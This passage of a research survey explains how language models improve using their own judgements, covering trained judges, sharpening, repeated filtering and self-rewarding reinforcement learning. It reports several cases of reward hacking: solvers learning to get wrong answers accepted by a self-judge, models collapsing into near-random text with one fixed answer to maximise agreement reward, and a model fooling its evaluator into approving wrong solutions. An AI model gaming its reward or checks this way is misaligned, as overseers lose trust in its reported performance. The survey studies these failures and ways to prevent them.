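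To test the judge, Wu and Raghunathan put it in a loop with Qwen3-8B as the generator. The generator answers, and if the judge rejects the answer, the generator uses the critique to revise it. The loop ends when the judge accepts an answer or after a fixed number of rounds. To find difficult questions, they had Qwen3-8B try each one 32 times. It got the "hard" questions right at least once but less than 20% of the time, and it never got the "hardest" ones right.

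The largest gains were on science questions from SciKnowEval, which covers biology, chemistry, physics and materials science.

| Generator and judge | Hardest questions | Hard questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B, no judge | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, judging itself without training | 2.1% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, with the trained judge | 21.0% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, no judge | 8.9% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, no judge | 8.0% | 23.6% |

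(The first figure is not zero because a new attempt can succeed even after 32 failures.)

Untrained self-judging made almost no difference, so the extra attempts alone can't explain the improvement. But the reference solutions may have taught the judge scientific facts as well as how to find errors, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. The comparison with the larger models is also somewhat unfair, because they answered without judging or revision.

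The gains in mathematics were smaller. On hard problems, accuracy after the last round was 27.4% with the trained judge and 20.6% with the untrained one, both with 8 billion parameters. On the hardest problems, it was only 5.5% with the trained judge. With smaller trained judges, accuracy on hard problems was 26.4% at 4 billion parameters and 21.7% at 1.7 billion, still slightly higher than with the untrained 8-billion-parameter judge.

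Wu and Raghunathan also examined how much of the benefit came from better verdicts and how much from better critiques. Without training, the judge's scores kept rising over the rounds while accuracy stayed about the same. With training, the judge's precision was about three to five times as high when it accepted the same share of solutions.

One experiment measured the value of the critiques alone by replacing the judge's verdicts with perfect ones from the known answers. When an answer was wrong, the baseline was to tell the generator only that its solution appeared to be incorrect. Giving it the untrained judge's critiques instead raised final accuracy on hard problems by 5.2 points, and the trained judge's critiques added another 3.2.

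The untrained critiques provided more than half of the 8.4-point gain. The model could often say something useful about a wrong answer as long as something else had identified it as wrong. When it had to judge the answers itself, it accepted too many wrong ones for its critiques to help much.

Even the trained judge's critiques could be muddled. In a problem about a watch that loses two and a half minutes a day, the judge criticises the solution for giving the elapsed time as 140 hours, then calculates the same figure itself. But it also suggests calculating the correction from the actual elapsed time, which addresses the solution's real error of using the time shown by the slow watch. A solver could benefit from the second comment if it ignored the first.

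### Training the solver with critiques

After using self-trained verification to train only the judge, Wu and Raghunathan trained the generator with a method they call verifier-in-the-loop training. They started with a Qwen3-8B model that had already gone through ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics until it stopped improving. The model answered a problem, received critiques from the trained judge and revised its answer. It earned a reward if its final answer matched the known answer. The judge was not trained any further.

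This training, which one would expect to make the generator better at using critiques, also made it better at solving problems on its first attempt, with no judge involved. First-attempt accuracy rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on hard problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same additional computation brought no improvement.

The improvement in first attempts may be less surprising than Wu and Raghunathan suggest. A correct first answer makes a correct final answer more likely, so training tends to encourage correct first answers, as it did in the experiments by Kumar and colleagues.

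To test how much the quality of the critiques mattered, Wu and Raghunathan repeated the training with the generator's own critiques. In this version, neither the generator nor the critic saw a reference solution. In another version, they replaced the critique with the first half of a reference solution for the generator to continue. The table gives average accuracy over the hard and hardest problems.

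| Training of the generator | First attempt | After 20 rounds of revision |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| Continuing half of a reference solution | 29.1% | 38.5% |
| Loop with its own untrained critiques | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| Loop with the trained judge | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The generator's own critiques produced 6.1 of the 7.5 points gained on the first attempt. The trained judge helped more after 20 rounds, adding almost four points to what the generator achieved with its own critiques. A poor critic may therefore be nearly as good as a much better one for training a solver, though it is clearly worse for guiding revisions.

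This is possible because the reward depends on the final answer, not the critique. If a bad critique leads to a wrong answer, the generator gets no reward, and training doesn't reinforce what it did. If a critique leads to a right answer that the generator would otherwise have missed, training can reinforce that answer. Critiques can therefore help even if some are bad, as long as they lead to right answers often enough.

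On hard problems, even a few more right answers can make a large difference. The generator in the earlier example is right 1% of the time, so only 8% of its groups of eight answers contain a right answer to learn from. If critiques and revisions raised the chance of a right final answer to 5%, that share would rise to 34%, even though the critiques would still fail most of the time.

The experiment doesn't show how much the content of the critiques contributed to the better first attempts. To measure that, Wu and Raghunathan would have needed to repeat the training with a generator that was told only that its answer appeared to be wrong. Some of the gain may have come from having more chances to revise, since the training by Kumar and colleagues used no critiques and still improved first answers.

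A solver may also need practice before it can make good use of critiques. Wu and Raghunathan compared revising an answer repeatedly with choosing among independent answers, using the same amount of computation for each. Revising worked better for the original Qwen3-8B and for the generator trained in the loop, but choosing worked better for the generator trained only with ordinary reinforcement learning. This is probably because ordinary reinforcement learning had rewarded that generator's first answers and never its use of feedback.

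Even the version with the generator's own critiques depended on outside information, because the reward always came from known answers. If the reward had come from the generator's own verdicts, training would have reinforced the wrong answers it tended to accept. Wu and Raghunathan ran only one round of training in the loop. They suggest that more rounds might help, since a better generator would make subtler mistakes for the judge to learn from. Each round would still need problems with known answers for the generator and reference solutions for the judge.

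## How long can a model keep improving on its own judgement?

In an ideal case, even a mediocre judge could take a model almost to perfect accuracy. Filtering multiplies the odds of a right answer by t/f, the judge's true-positive rate divided by its false-positive rate. If developers train the model to reproduce the accepted answers, and the same judge then filters the new model's answers, the odds rise by the same factor again. After n rounds,

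odds of a right answer = starting odds × (t/f)^n.

Suppose a generator is right 30% of the time, and the judge accepts 70% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. Each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by 1.4, so accuracy rises from 30% to 37.5%, then 45.7%, then 54.0%. It reaches 92.5% after ten rounds and keeps approaching 100%.

Models that train on their own judgements have often stopped improving after two or three rounds of filtering or a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, and some have then got much worse.

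### The errors that survive

The calculation assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. But some wrong answers are easier to recognise than others, and filtering removes those first. The table compares three judges that differ only in which wrong answers they accept. All three accept 70% of right answers and, at the start, 50% of wrong ones.

| Round | Accepts every wrong answer 50% of the time | Accepts half of them 30% of the time, half 70% | Accepts half of them 20% of the time, half 80% |
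|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 1 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 45.7% | 42.0% | 38.2% |
| 3 | 54.0% | 44.3% | 36.1% |
| 10 | 92.5% | 46.1% | 18.4% |

In the middle column, the obvious errors soon disappear, and the judge accepts the remaining ones as often as it accepts right answers. Its false-positive rate climbs from 50% to 58% in the second round and 64% in the third, although the judge hasn't changed. Once the rate reaches 70%, Youden's index is zero and accuracy stops rising. In the last column, the judge accepts the persuasive errors more often than right answers, so accuracy falls once the obvious errors are mostly gone.

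All three judges produce the same accuracy after one round, so measuring t and f at the start can't show how long the improvement will last. For the improvement to continue, the judge has to be better than chance at recognising the errors that are left.

The ideal case also requires the judge to give a fresh verdict in every round. A judge that always gave the same verdict on the same answer would make all its rejections in the first round.

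A famous result in machine learning seems to offer more hope. In 1990, the computer scientist Robert Schapire proved that methods only slightly better than chance can be combined into one that is almost always right, a technique known as boosting. His construction trains three classifiers, which are programs that sort examples into categories. The first learns from ordinary examples. The second learns from a selection on which the first is right exactly half of the time, and the third from examples on which the first two disagree. The three then vote. If each is wrong on at most 40% of the examples chosen for it, the vote is wrong at most

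3 × 0.4² − 2 × 0.4³ = 35.2%

of the time. Using such votes as the classifiers in a larger vote, and repeating this, brings the error towards zero.

But boosting needs each new classifier to do better than chance on examples chosen because the earlier ones often got them wrong. It also needs correct labels to find those examples. A model that judges its own work may do no better than chance at recognizing the errors it still makes, and it has no labels to identify them.

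### What a model can learn from itself

A more basic objection to self-improvement comes from information theory. According to a theorem called the data-processing inequality, processing data can't increase the information it contains about something else. So it seems that a model can't learn anything by training only on its own answers and judgements.

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* accepts the theorem but argues that the gain can be computational. The clues of a sudoku determine the solution, but finding it takes work. Someone who has solved the puzzle and remembers the solution can give it immediately the next time, without any new clues. Similarly, a model may contain knowledge that it can use only after a long search, and training can let it give the result of that search in its first answer.

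The paper calls this "sharpening". Sharpening trains the model to give the answer with the highest self-reward straight away, where a self-reward is any score the model can calculate for an answer without outside help. The simplest self-reward is the probability the model assigns to the whole answer. The theory uses the logarithm of this probability, which ranks answers in the same order.

A model needs training to give the answer to which it already assigns the highest probability because it writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. Suppose it begins a solution one way 60% of the time, and this beginning leads to ten different answers with equal probability, so each has a probability of 6%. It begins another way 40% of the time, and 90% of those solutions continue identically, so their answer has a probability of 36%. A program that always picks the most likely next word takes the first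 path and never finds the most likely answer. Finding that answer can require an enormous search, although calculating the probability of any given answer is easy.

In experiments with seven models and six tasks, generating 50 answers and choosing the most probable one was often more accurate than picking the most likely next word at each step. For some pairs of models and tasks, the researchers then trained the model on the chosen answers. The trained models performed better even without the extra sampling, so training had preserved at least part of the benefit of choosing among 50 answers.

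The reinforcement learning formula from the first section shows what happens when this continues. If the score is the logarithm of the answer's probability and β = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. Suppose the model answers the original bakery question with 408 half the time, and with 398 and 384 a quarter of the time each. On the question about 17 baker's dozens, it gives the wrong answer (204) 60% of the time and the right answer (221) 40% of the time.

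| Round | Right answers, 17 boxes of 24 | Right answers, 17 baker's dozens |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50% | 40% |
| 1 | 67% | 31% |
| 2 | 89% | 16% |
| 3 | 99% | 4% |

The same training makes one answer nearly certain and nearly eliminates the other. If training on one question doesn't affect the others, even complete sharpening can't raise accuracy above the share of questions on which the model's preferred answer is already right. For instance, sharpening Llama-3-8B-Instruct towards its majority answers would stop near the 43% that majority voting reached on the mathematics problems described earlier, although the model could solve nearly all of them given enough attempts. In practice, training on one question can change the answers to others, so this limit may not hold exactly.

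Sharpening by filtering also requires the model to produce its best answers often enough for the program to find them. If the preferred answer has a probability of one in 10,000, the model needs about 10,000 attempts to produce it once. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* proves that reinforcement learning can avoid this requirement if it deliberately explores unusual answers.

### What the theory of self-rewarding proves

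*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to repeated rounds. In each round, the model generates pairs of answers, and the reward for each answer is again the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it. The updated model then provides the rewards for the next round.

Their main theorem is about how strongly the model comes to prefer one answer. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it says that the share of questions on which the favourite answer has a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most

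(1 / (γδ√n)) × (1/√c + √κ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)).

Here n is the number of examples in each round, T is the number of rounds, and c is the lowest probability the model gives its most likely answer on any question in any round. The symbol γ is the smallest difference in log-probability between the most likely answer and the second most likely. The symbol κ is the average of one divided by the probability the starting model gives its most likely answer. If that probability is 25% on every question, κ is 4.

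Fu and colleagues emphasise that the term with κ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and conclude that repetition can rescue a model that starts with little confidence in any answer. Their bound supports this much less strongly than they suggest. They define c over all rounds, including the start, so κ can never be greater than 1/c. The second term in the brackets is therefore never larger than the first, and any number of extra rounds can at most halve the bound.

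The theorem also assumes that c and γ are above zero throughout and that the available models include the one the update aims at. Most importantly, its criterion for success doesn't include correctness, so a model that always answered 204 to the question about baker's dozens would count as a complete success. The theorem can explain why a self-rewarding model becomes consistent, but whether the model becomes more accurate depends on how often its favourite answers are right.

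### Repeated rounds of filtering

Song and colleagues tested repeated rounds of self-improvement on grade-school mathematics, using Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. In each round, the model answered the questions, reasoned about each answer before judging it, and was then trained on the answers it accepted. The generation-verification gap, which measures how much the model's judgement can still improve its average answer, fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. It fell at about the same rate for every model, so larger models did not keep improving for longer. They also tried reinforcement learning for the update, and found the same saturation on the harder MATH problems.

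In the first round, accuracy rose by more than the gap for the 7B and 14B models. The extra gain came from learning the required answer format.

The judging method affected how quickly the gap closed. When the 7B model scored answers by the probability it gave to the label "Correct", the gap was near zero after one round. Song and colleagues found that this method immediately pushed accuracy on individual questions towards 0% or 100%, whereas judging after written reasoning raised accuracy a little on most questions. Selection can't change accuracy on a question once the model's answers to it are all right or all wrong.

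Repeated filtering also reduced the variety of the answers. Over the rounds, pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts is right) rose for small k but fell for large k. For example, suppose a model is right 60% of the time on one question and 5% of the time on another. After training, it is right 90% of the time on the first but only 0.1% of the time on the second, because the judge preferred a common wrong answer. Average pass@1 rises from 32.5% to about 45%, while average pass@100 falls from 99.7% to 54.8%. Even a better judge would now have far fewer right answers to choose from on the second question.

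A limited supply of questions can stop a loop even when the judge is perfect. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, analyse a model that trains on answers approved by a reliable outside checker. Leaving out some small terms, their guarantee for each round is

new accuracy ≥ 1 − k/√(old accuracy),

where k (here not a number of attempts) gets smaller as the number of questions grows. With k = 0.2 and a starting accuracy of 30%, the guaranteed accuracy rises to 63%, 75% and 77%, and then levels off. A more accurate model has more of its answers accepted, which gives it more to learn from in the next round. But this effect fades as accuracy rises. If the model starts below about 4%, too few answers pass, and the formula guarantees no improvement. These are guaranteed minimums, not predictions, so a real model could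 do better.

### Rewarding agreement

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning instead of separate rounds of filtering. The model answered each problem 32 times, and every answer that matched the most common one earned a reward. They trained it separately on three sets of mathematics problems and tested it on recent competition problems.

The model's peak accuracy was about twice its accuracy before training, whichever of the three sets it trained on. On two of the sets, this peak roughly matched that of a model trained with the correct answers. On the third, DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, it reached about 75% of the final accuracy of a model trained with the correct answers. Part of the gain may not have depended on the votes being right, because *Spurious Rewards* found that Qwen models could improve even with random rewards.

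On DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward suddenly rose. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. Training on MATH for more than two passes through the data led to a similar collapse. The reward allows this because a model that answered 408 to every question would always agree with itself and earn the maximum.

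Accuracy did not collapse when the researchers trained the model on the small test sets themselves, one of which had only 30 problems, without the correct answers. The model soon gave the same answer every time it saw a given problem. All its answers then earned the same reward, so it had nothing more to learn from them. With thousands of problems, the model keeps meeting new ones on which its answers disagree, and it can remove all the disagreement by giving one answer to every problem. Training on the test sets was stable, but it improved accuracy only modestly over a majority vote by the untrained model.

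He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found the same rise and fall with other rewards that a model calculates from its own answers. Some of these rewards are based on confidence in a single answer, and others on agreement between several. Every method eventually led to collapse, but at different times. The timing depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched correctness, and much less on engineering choices.

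He et al. therefore count the training steps before the collapse and use that number to predict how much a model would gain from reinforcement learning with correct answers. They also confirm that small datasets can prevent collapse, even if all the model's initial preferences are wrong.

### Letting the model mark its own answers

A model that checks whether a solution is correct might avoid the weakness of rewarding mere agreement. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) describe in detail the integration experiment that also appears in *RLSR*. They first used a simpler task called Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 19, one solution is (7 × 3) − 2.

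Qwen 2.5 7B tried to solve the puzzles, and a fixed copy of it judged the solutions without seeing the correct answers. The judge's instructions came in four versions. With three of them, the solver eventually learned to get wrong answers accepted. With the most explicit version, the judge remained reliable, and the solver improved by about 20%, as much as it did when an exact program checked its answers.

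The researchers used the checking program to see when the judge was being fooled, though it provided no rewards in the self-judging runs. They then revised the instructions to reduce false positives. Without a program like this, they could have mistaken the rising rewards of the three failed runs for success.

On simple integration problems, the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates were both about 10%, and the solver kept improving. The false-positive rate rose gradually during training, as one would expect if the solver stopped making obvious errors first.

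In the full loop, the model also generated its own practice problems, 9,000 variants of questions from the MIT Integration Bee, a university competition. After training, it scored 43% on the competition's qualifying exam. *RLSR* reported this as an 8% gain, followed by a plateau. GPT-4o scored 42%, but a one-point difference means little on a 20-problem exam. The model provided its own rewards, but people wrote the competition problems on which the practice questions were based and designed the judge's instructions.

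Simonds and colleagues also used GPT-4o to judge a different 7B model that was already better at the exam, scoring 50% to GPT-4o's 42%. The 7B model's score rose to 67% and was still rising when the researchers stopped to save money. This is direct evidence that a judge can help a model that solves the problems better than the judge does, although the model was not judging its own work.

### Judging open-ended answers

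Many questions have no single correct answer for a program to check. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained models on medical and academic questions, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge. Each question came with a list of weighted criteria. The judge decided whether an answer met each criterion, and the reward was based on the weights of the criteria that the answer met.

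Their method also estimates how much each word or part of a word contributed to the judge's decision, and divides the reward accordingly. Qwen2.5-1.5B improved from 32.2 to 39.5 on HealthBench, a set of health questions, with ordinary GRPO, which gives one reward to the whole answer. It reached 44.5 with the divided reward. A larger model outside the training loop graded these tests.

Zhang and colleagues then compared the frozen copy with larger judges. The table gives the scores before training and after training with each judge.

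| Test | Before training | Frozen copy, 1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HealthBench | 32.2 | 44.5 | 45.3 | 43.7 | 45.9 |
| RaR-Medicine | 27.7 | 35.5 | 36.6 | 34.5 | 36.3 |
| ResearchQA | 41.2 | 55.0 | 55.6 | 56.8 | 55.4 |
| RaR-Science | 36.2 | 43.3 | 43.1 | 43.6 | 43.5 |

A judge with 20 times as many parameters was hardly better than a frozen copy of the model itself. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model can provide enough feedback to improve itself. But the datasets came with criteria that contain much of what a judge would otherwise need to know. A small model may not know that an answer about chest pain should mention emergency care, but it can check for this when given a criterion that includes it. This could also explain why larger judges made so little difference. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can apply good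 criteria to its own answers, but it doesn't show that the model could improve as much without them.

### Delaying the collapse

Since accuracy peaks before it collapses, the simplest remedy is to stop training before the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO problems with their correct answers and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. At that point the model was also close to its best accuracy on the other tests. This method needs some correct answers from outside the model, but only to decide when to stop.

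The researchers also tried freezing the judge. They took majority votes from the original model once, before training, and used them as the answer key throughout. Training became much more stable, and the results were about as good as with votes from the changing model, so updating the judge had brought little benefit. Frozen answers can't drift towards a single response to every question, but their errors remain even as the model improves. A frozen judge that reads each new solution can still be fooled, as happened with three of the four sets of instructions for Countdown.

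Training on easier questions also helped. When Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on only the easiest third of DAPO, it kept improving through three passes and became about as accurate as a model trained with correct answers on the whole set. They could choose these questions without an answer key by taking those on which the model's answers agreed most often. A model's most frequent answers are more likely to be right on easy questions, so sharpening does less harm there. Liu and colleagues show that moving gradually from easy to hard questions can give better guarantees than a fixed mixture, but only under certain conditions, including a moderate difference in difficulty between the stages.

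Chojecki (2025) argues in *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* that self-correction typically fails to produce lasting improvement when a model's judgements are as noisy as its answers, and he recommends strengthening the judge instead of the generator. But his central inequality is a sufficient condition for improvement, so a loop that doesn't meet it may still improve.

One way to strengthen a judge is to look for the tricks that currently fool it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) does this for clinical counselling and creative writing, using a reward model trained on preferences between answers. During training, a language model regularly reads samples of the generator's work and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour. A judge then applies the penalties to every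 answer.

Without the penalties, the reward kept rising while scores on outside tests eventually fell. The bad habits spread to most answers, and even to the generator's reasoning, which the reward model didn't score directly. With the penalties, training could continue longer and outside scores improved. The method still helped after the researchers retrained the reward model on the habits they had found, which suggests that correcting a judge once is not enough. But the original reward came from a separate model, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could find its own blind spots this way.

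Another possibility is to train the judge alongside the generator. *V₁* (2026) does this with a single model that writes programs and scores them, and reports better first attempts than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Because the judge may learn to give every program a score of 0.5, it earns a reward only when its score is within 0.2 of the truth (0 for a wrong program and 1 for a right one). When the judge trains on pairs of wrong programs, the model may also start writing empty programs, because these are easy to recognise as wrong and earn the judge a high reward. Tests determine which programs are right in both kinds of training, so this judge improves because it regularly receives outside information.

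He and colleagues report what they call preliminary evidence that a model can improve for longer without such information when it verifies solutions to problems that are much easier to check than to solve. In their experiment, self-verification did not lead to the collapse they saw with confidence and agreement. However, Simonds and colleagues' failures on Countdown show that an easy check doesn't prevent failure if the judge carries it out carelessly.

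A small number of correct answers may also keep self-improvement from collapsing. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model earns rewards based on how an evaluator answers questions about its solutions. When the model served as its own evaluator, it improved at first, but with much longer training it learned to make the evaluator answer "Yes" to wrong solutions. Accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 10% or even 1% of the problems prevented the collapse.

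The result with 1% is surprising because a trick that fooled the evaluator on all the other problems would still earn 99% of the maximum reward. An honest solver would earn less unless it was almost always right. The few correct answers may have discouraged the trick before it became common, or may only have delayed it until after the experiment ended. Egashira and colleagues needed far more outside checking, at every second step, to prevent the collapse caused by their "python" fault.
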